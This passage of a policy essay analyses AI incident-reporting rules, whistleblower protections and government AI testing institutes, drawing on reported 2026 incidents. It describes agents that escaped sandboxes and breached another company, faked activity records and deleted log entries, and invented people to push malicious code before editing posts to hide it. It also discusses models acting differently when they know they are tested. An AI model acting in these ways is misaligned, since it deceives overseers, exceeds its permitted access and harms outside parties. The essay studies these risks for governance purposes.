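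That reading is debatable. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, but METR found that agents also researched how to fake the records of their activity, and succeeded in small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. A company could hardly claim that a hacking test was designed to provoke the faking of records. But the law also requires the deception to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that cheating on a test did not.

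An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach but harder to defend when hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control and attacked another company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, but he could do so only because the companies had already made the incident public.

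The changes to SB 53 that OpenAI requested in August would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. As Chen quotes it, the proposal covers conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify. The visa applications probably wouldn't, and neither would the invented agent's deletion of its log entry, because that agent never left its developer's network.

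### Why the EU duty applied, and how the next case could escape it

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, and the list that DLA Piper (2025) quotes does not mention hacking as such. But the Code of Practice sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The breach fits that category well because agents gained administrator-level access at another company and took private data. Counting from July 20, OpenAI had until July 25 to report it.

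Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required OpenAI to file a report. Two features of the case made it easier to classify than the next one may be.

Serious harm was easier to point to partly because there was a victim outside OpenAI. If the agents had gained the same control over OpenAI's own network and stopped there, serious harm would have been much harder to show. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) puts another OpenAI incident, involving a wiki, below the Act's reporting threshold.

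The other is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already sold, took part in the attack, although an internal research model did most of the damage. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have relied more heavily on the Act's exemption for research and testing, and the EU might have had no right to hear about the more dangerous model.

European rules may also be poorly suited to incidents in which no single agent is clearly to blame. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise draft guidelines for assuming that one system causes one failure. Those guidelines cover AI used in high-risk settings such as critical infrastructure, so they did not apply to OpenAI's test, but the same problem could arise with general-purpose models. All the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one company, which could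 reconstruct what they did from its own records. If agents from three companies had cooperated, each company might have seen only a few odd messages and decided it had nothing serious to report.

Victims don't have an obvious way to report an attack to the AI Office either. Its public complaints tool excludes breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security, and a separate channel is for companies that build products on the model in question. A hacked company that doesn't use the attacker's model seems to be excluded from both, even though Hugging Face was the first to notice this attack.

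### The American response

The White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October. After Anthropic's disclosures that month, it said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, to work out how companies should notify federal officials. Companies may hesitate to report their failures frankly to Michael's office because he works under Pete Hegseth, who threatened in February to use emergency powers against Anthropic.

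The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. In Hoefer's summary, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set up, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An event doesn't count if an outsider's malicious instructions were the primary cause. The guidance also covers near misses.

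These definitions are much better suited to early warning than California's. The invented agent's behaviour would clearly be a control incident, as would the takeover that OpenAI discovered on July 5. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one too. The breaches in Irregular's tests are harder to classify, because the developer had told the models to hack and a human mistake had made the breaches possible. The classification would partly depend on whether the models realised they were attacking real organisations.

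The guidance asks companies to keep logs that agents can't easily alter, preserve evidence, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering the July 5 compromise. Agents found another way out the following day. A proper search for the root cause might have revealed the agents' messages and delayed the restart.

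But the guidance is voluntary, and the task force's "must" did not come with a new law. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on November 30, 2026, that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). That authority would be useful only if officials heard about an incident while it was still going on.

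### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, published a brief in September on how to repair these rules. It observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and hacked companies, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends seven changes:

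1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences.
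7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face case is a good test of the first two. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report the July 5 compromise as a near miss. Officials would have heard by July 8 under New York's 72-hour deadline, three days before the breach began, and by July 10 under the EU Code's five-day deadline. Under California's 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until July 20, a week after the breach was over. Reporting the June 27 alert would have given officials more time, but OpenAI's staff didn't think the alert was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have reported it under any definition.

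It isn't clear that officials would have used the warning well. OpenAI's responders had the logs and still thought it was safe to restart. An agency would, however, have the advantage of being able to compare companies. If Anthropic had noticed its models' breaches by then and reported them, an official could have seen that hacking tests at two leading companies were reaching the live internet, and warned every developer to check its sandboxes. For that to work, the agency would need staff who read near-miss reports promptly, including the many that turn out to be trivial. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and events that cause harm as incidents, but notes that "AI incident" has no agreed definition.

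The case for independent investigations is also strong. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice and gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts. But OpenAI set the scope, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well it had responded to the warnings, which a regulator would especially want to know. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions.

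METR has since called for much deeper access in future investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such investigations would take time, so METR also suggests narrower initial ones to establish the basic facts quickly.

Better attribution would have helped the State Department and the police. Preserving data matters because agents may tamper with the evidence, as some did here. Investigators also need tools that can handle the volume. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model on its own servers. A government agency that relied on commercial models could have the same problem during an emergency.

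### Would safe harbours help?

A candid incident report might say what engineers knew and which safeguards had failed. Hoefer points out that these details would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Kolt and colleagues wanted safe harbours to ease this fear. In the EU, the Commission states only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That wouldn't stop a lawyer from using the facts in the report.

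Fear of consequences may also affect outside investigators. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting researchers in influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission suggests that companies' goodwill is a poor basis for an investigation.

The best-known precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. American pilots and air traffic controllers can use it to report near misses in confidence, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, does not use the reports for enforcement, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

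Pilots report to an agency that can't take away their licences. This part of the system would transfer fairly easily to AI, because companies could report near misses to NIST, which isn't a regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and discusses the difference between schemes run by regulators and those run by other agencies. The current American plan blurs the distinction, since the same reports may go to NIST, the NSA and CISA, while a Pentagon official designs a separate notification process.

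Aviation's promise of anonymity would work badly for frontier AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and any detailed account of the July 5 compromise would have identified OpenAI to its competitors. Aviation also makes its promise to individuals, who may report a mistake their employer would prefer to hide, whereas a company's lawyers would review its report line by line.

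The main objection to safe harbours is that they could shield negligence. Suppose OpenAI had reported the July 5 compromise, received immunity for it, and restarted its tests two days later anyway. If the immunity covered the underlying events, Hugging Face might have been unable to sue over the decision that exposed it to the attack. A narrower rule would protect only the report. Hugging Face couldn't use the report as evidence, but could still prove the same facts from logs and testimony, and OpenAI would remain liable for what it did after reporting.

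Buie-Moltz quotes two business professors on this problem. Timothy Laseter fears companies will hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, in which companies need both incentives to disclose defects and credible consequences if they fail to act. Parker's approach seems better for incidents that have already hurt someone, because the victim often knows something happened and the company has less to gain from silence. Laseter's concern applies most to near misses like the one on June 27, which would have left no trace outside OpenAI if the company had kept quiet. A safe harbour limited to near misses, with a short reporting deadline and a duty to fix the problem, would follow aviation's example and leave victims free to sue if the same failure later harmed them.

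## Whistleblowers at AI companies

An employee can report a near miss to the authorities even if the company keeps it quiet. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their equity in the company, which gave them a strong financial reason to say nothing. William Saunders, a safety researcher who left that February, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it, according to a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press.

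Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million of vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down in response to press coverage and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after those routes failed.

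In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI had made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, the Washington Post reported. An SEC rule forbids anyone to obstruct reports to the commission, so the complaint had a clear legal basis if the allegation was true. But the rule covers reports about violations of securities law, so it would do little for an employee who worried that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

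### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Suppose an engineer thinks her company's hacking tests are so poorly isolated that the models could reach the internet. Unless some law requires better isolation, she has no violation to report. California's general whistleblower statute would not protect her, because it covers only employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, as the think tank LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Unlike most states, New York extends similar protection to private employees.

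Trade secret law has the same gap. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

SB 53 partly closed this gap in California by letting some employees report catastrophic risks. The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in the Senate in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act.

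| | SB 53 (California) | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; under an older statute, any employee who reports a violation of law | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders and board members, plus colleagues and relatives at risk of retaliation |
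| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues with power to act | The employer or public authorities, and in some cases the public |
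| What counts as retaliation | Any retaliation for a report; the act also bans contracts and policies that prevent one | Dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting, harassment and other discrimination, even after the job ends | Any unjustified harm at work, including threats and attempts |
| Who must prove what | The employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment; the company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The same | The worker shows a report and a harm; the employer must then justify its action |
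| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |

Under the text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, an employee may report a danger before anyone gets hurt and needs only reasonable cause to believe in it. The text doesn't support the Public Press's claim that the act mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred. The danger must still meet the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI expects this threshold to discourage people from reporting, since nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of risk with much precision. In New York, a serious danger to one person can be enough for a report to be protected.

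SB 53's whistleblower rules cover any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, including a small model it distilled from a large one. The law's reporting duty is narrower on this point, so an employee could report a danger that the company itself might not have to report. However, the rules help only employees of frontier developers, and in January 2026 LawAI could find only two companies publicly known to qualify, OpenAI and xAI.

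An employee's right to report violations depends on what the law requires of the company. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. An employee who told the attorney general that OpenAI had broken the law by not reporting it would have had trouble showing that this belief was reasonable. The law's narrow definition of an incident therefore makes it riskier for employees to speak up.

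The federal bill covers more people and sets a lower threshold for how severe a danger must be, but one phrase could undo much of this. Unless the company broke a federal law, an employee reporting a danger must show a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. In the invented case of the agent that deleted its log entry, the company could say it had restored the permissions check and opened an inquiry. A judge would then have to decide whether that response was appropriate, perhaps while the agent was still running. The bill's clause on security lapses is simpler and would let an employee report a poorly secured server before anyone stole a model from it.

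SB 53 excludes contractors, and the federal bill covers only violations of federal law, so a contractor who reported a breach of SB 53 might have no protection under either. Outside evaluators who work for a testing organisation rather than the developer are in a similar position. If one of them discovered that a developer had published only its favourable results, the developer could respond by ending the partnership. The EU directive covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, but it would probably do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco.

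A dismissal at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the law protected her objections, she would have to show only that they probably contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then have the heavier burden of proof. Gitau and colleagues propose going further by presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. SB 53 might not have helped her, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover risks to children.

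The remedies are modest by industry standards. Under the federal bill, someone who earned $300,000 a year and spent a year out of work could claim $600,000 in double back pay, much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Courts have not settled whether whistleblowers can recover unvested equity, according to Gitau and colleagues. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. However, SB 53 lets an employee seek a court order before trial, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would deter others from speaking up. Under the federal bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days.

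### The amendments of September 2025

The Public Press found that early drafts of SB 53 would have protected every employee, contractor, board member and officer. Newsom's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. Amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the final votes, limited the new protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The California State Assembly warned in an analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill after the late changes. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, later said he couldn't remember the details of the changes, and his office would not name the people involved.

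Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, were early supporters but objected to the result. How many people lost protection depends on how courts interpret "responsible". LawAI points out that the whistleblower chapter counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. Anyone who works on information security could therefore qualify under a broad reading, but only part of the safety team would under a narrow one. Either way, every employee can still report a violation of SB 53 under the older statute.

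Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower text. He told the Public Press that protecting too many people would lead to more unfair use of the protections, and that the companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. LawAI adds that people whose job is to manage risk are likely to make better-informed reports, which would matter to an agency with only one or two experts to read them.

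The trade secret argument is the weaker of the two. SB 53 already limits who sees the secrets, whoever makes the report, because it protects only reports to officials and certain people inside the company and exempts employees' reports to the state from public records requests. Contractors also do much of the red-teaming and safety testing at frontier companies, so the amendments excluded some of the people most likely to notice a problem.

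The final version of SB 53 kept the anonymous internal reporting channel at large developers. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the act with this and with requiring companies to tell staff their rights. The company must update the employee who filed a report every month and show the reports to its directors each quarter, unless a report accuses them. But a company can more easily guess who wrote a report when fewer people are allowed to use the channel, and SB 53 doesn't clearly forbid it from trying to find out.

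### Jacob Coxon's warning and the bills in Congress

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a thread on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He was concerned about companies racing to build self-improving models.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect Coxon's public warning. Both protect reports to particular recipients, and a post on X does not legally count as a report to any of them. Both also require a specific danger, whereas Coxon was describing the direction of a whole industry. Kokotajlo, too, wanted to be free to speak publicly. SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts, or the federal bill's rule against waiving its rights by contract, would have helped him only if he had gone to officials or Congress. The EU directive protects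 public disclosure in some cases, such as when authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

A protected disclosure can name a model, a test and a date, which gives an investigator something to check, but a public warning is more likely to influence politicians. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, according to Semafor's sources, Coxon's resignation was a large part of why Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began working on a bipartisan safety bill. But President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

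In late September, Grassley tried to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked a range of bills this way in the last week before the recess. Grassley's attempt evidently failed too, because Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on November 5.

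The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has many public supporters. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the Senate committee responsible for the bill to back it. Representative Obernolte, who had attacked Biden's reporting order, is a co-sponsor. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. If neither version passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

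### Paying for tips about smuggled chips

None of these laws pays people to come forward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would, but only for reports of illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. A whistleblower whose original information led to successful enforcement would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill would ban retaliation and protect confidentiality. It would exclude federal employees who learn of smuggling through their jobs and people on terrorism or sanctions lists.

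A reward can make up for what a whistleblower stands to lose. A 10 percent reward on a collected fine of $20 million would be $2 million, about as much as Kokotajlo risked. Rewards also suit smuggling because it is clearly illegal and leaves invoices and shipping records that investigators can check. But large rewards attract speculative tips, and BIS would have to sort through them when it already struggles with its licensing workload.

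The same approach would work less well for AI safety. Awards are a share of the fine, so whistleblowers would get nothing for reporting the many dangers that aren't illegal. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000. To reward safety warnings, a legislature would need larger fines, or a fund that paid for useful information whether or not anyone had broken the law.

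### What employees know, and what keeps them quiet

A company's filing describes what its managers know and have agreed to disclose. An employee can tell officials what the filing leaves out, for example that managers ignored a warning or ran a test in a way that made a model look weaker than it was. A member of the OpenAI team that saw some of the agents' escape in late May could have told officials about it weeks before the Hugging Face breach began. Employees may also be the only witnesses if an executive secretly orders changes to a model.

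But that team might not have realised how serious the problem was. Large companies divide up their work, often for good security reasons, so an engineer may see one strange log without knowing whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. Even OpenAI's incident responders, who had more information, misjudged the danger.

Employees who notice problems have a lot to lose by reporting them. Those on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to forbid retaliation through immigration status. LawAI observes that spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, so one person's report can put two careers at risk. The EU directive protects whistleblowers' relatives, but SB 53 does not.

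Military work is even harder to report. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The federal bill has no such exclusion, but it protects only "lawful" acts, so an engineer who gave classified details to an official without the right clearance would probably not be protected. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed in 2025 to work with the Defense Department, so some of the most dangerous uses of their models may be among the hardest to report.

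Whistleblowers can also be wrong. An employee who sees an agent delete a log entry may suspect deception when the cause is a faulty script. The "reasonable belief" standard protects reasonable mistakes, which seems right, since nobody can be certain before an investigation. But SB 53 lets employees use the internal channel if they act in good faith, and protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. If an employee used that channel to report an honest but poorly founded worry, the company could punish them and they would have no claim under the act.

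After a whistleblower reports a danger, someone has to judge whether the report is right. California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline that refers calls to the appropriate authority, but if the danger doesn't involve a violation of the law, it isn't clear which authority that is. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services can't force a company to change its behaviour, the attorney general has no clear mandate without a violation, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks.

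## The British and American AI testing institutes

Suppose a developer tells officials that its new model took over a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. To judge whether that is alarming, the officials need to know how well the network was defended, how earlier models did on it, and whether the developer had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Officials without technical staff could read the report and still be unable to judge the result.

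Few governments have such staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the US government can see much less of frontier AI development than it could of earlier technologies, which it helped fund and develop. CSET also says the Department of Homeland Security, which would naturally lead the response to an AI emergency, needs more AI expertise.

Britain and the United States have each set up a body to supply this expertise. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is CAISI, which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

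### Law, money and staff

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gets models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department and also depends on companies' cooperation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the centre into law, making it harder for a president to abolish.

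The British institute is much better funded than the American one. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. The science department (DSIT) gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year for the next four years. The government has since promised an extra £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money covers the same four years, the budget will average £90 million a year.

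The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as AISI, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The think tank IFP wants it to have 184 staff and $84 million, or about $457,000 per person to cover salaries, computing and outside contracts. At that rate, the present budget would pay for about 22 people.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) |
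|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Directorate of the science department | Division of the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | £60–66 million, before the extra £120 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | About 22 people at IFP's cost per head |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication | Publishes test results and an account of its own failures | Has stopped publishing its research |

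Both institutes are at a disadvantage on pay because public bodies can't offer equity. Kokotajlo's stake in OpenAI, for example, was worth nearly $2 million. AISI can at least offer researchers early access to unreleased models and priority use of public supercomputers.

The American centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. AP reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has run the centre since then. AISI had only an interim director in June, but its senior staff are close to decision-makers. Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September (Cabinet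 Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI reports that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and Anthropic did have a commercial interest in seeming to have the most powerful model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI was well placed to check Anthropic's claim, because it had run the same hacking tests on models since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors.

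The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Those tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many, so AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

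Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulation was also easier than a real attack on a well-run company, because AISI gave the model access to an undefended network and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, and that its tests could not establish whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model was still improving as it approached the token limit, so a patient attacker with more money might do better.

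Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, after getting stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers. A later version of Mythos passed it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic could tell the British government what its own model did, but no developer could easily have given the government a neutral comparison with other companies' models. AISI's result supported Anthropic's claim of a real advance and showed its limits. Another AISI study found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview might be released between August and November 2026, and anyone could download it. A minister could use that estimate to decide how quickly hospitals and power companies had to fix their security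 weaknesses.

### 122 runs and 19 unsanctioned actions

In July 2026 AISI was comparing an old simulated network with a new one. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

On July 28, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then went through the records with automated scans and expert reviewers. The institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

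| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. These figures therefore don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves a fifth of the time.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but says several cases came close to causing it, and that alert people did more to prevent it than any technical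 barrier.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had connected the agents to the internet and switched off the filters. He is right that this made an attack on a real target much more likely. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But these mistakes don't fully explain the attacks, because in some runs the agent went beyond the exercise even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told it to invent people or cover its tracks. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real, which matters a great deal for judging whether this was misalignment.

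The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that month were mainly attacks on computer systems. In its own records, AISI found agents trying to deceive strangers without being told to, which the institute had never seen before. British officials learned of this directly, three days after it began, without waiting for a company's lawyers to decide whether it was reportable. They could examine complete records of two rival companies' models doing the same task.

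The incident was also a failure by a government body. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit the decision soon enough. It also had no system designed to monitor these tests as they ran. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and plans an independent review by METR. A government that tests dangerous models with their safeguards off takes on some of the same risks as the developers, so its work needs checking too.

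### Weaknesses of the institutes

AISI has far more technical staff than the European AI Office but, unlike the Office, cannot demand access to a model. A company that disliked one of AISI's published results could give it less time with the next model, or none. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility gives AISI a reason to soften its criticism.

Another weakness is that outside testers have usually received the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research sells monitoring software and wants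 to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It could behave well for the testers and badly afterwards, in which case a clean result would mean little. It could also be more reckless in testing than in ordinary use, as the agent in AISI's study may have been if it thought the whole internet was part of the exercise. Testers need realistic tasks to avoid the first problem, but AISI's experience shows that connecting a task to the real world can be risky.

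The institutes recruit from the companies they test and can lose staff to them. AISI's leaders have included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. But an official who hopes to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it. A long waiting period before testers could join such a company would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also make badly paid jobs even less attractive.

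Both institutes have also moved closer to the security services. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on national security and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). Its interim director in 2026 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In October the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

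Some of this is justified. Intelligence agencies know what foreign hackers can do, and CSET notes that the American centre and the national laboratories use classified data to test whether models could help make chemical or biological weapons. Closer ties to the president might also bring the centre more money and attention. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that treating model safety as a security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion. It could also lead testers to concentrate on hackers and weapons and give less attention to accidents or misuse by the government. AISI has not narrowed its work that far under its new name, and still studies alignment and how to control misaligned models.

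### Evaluators inside the companies

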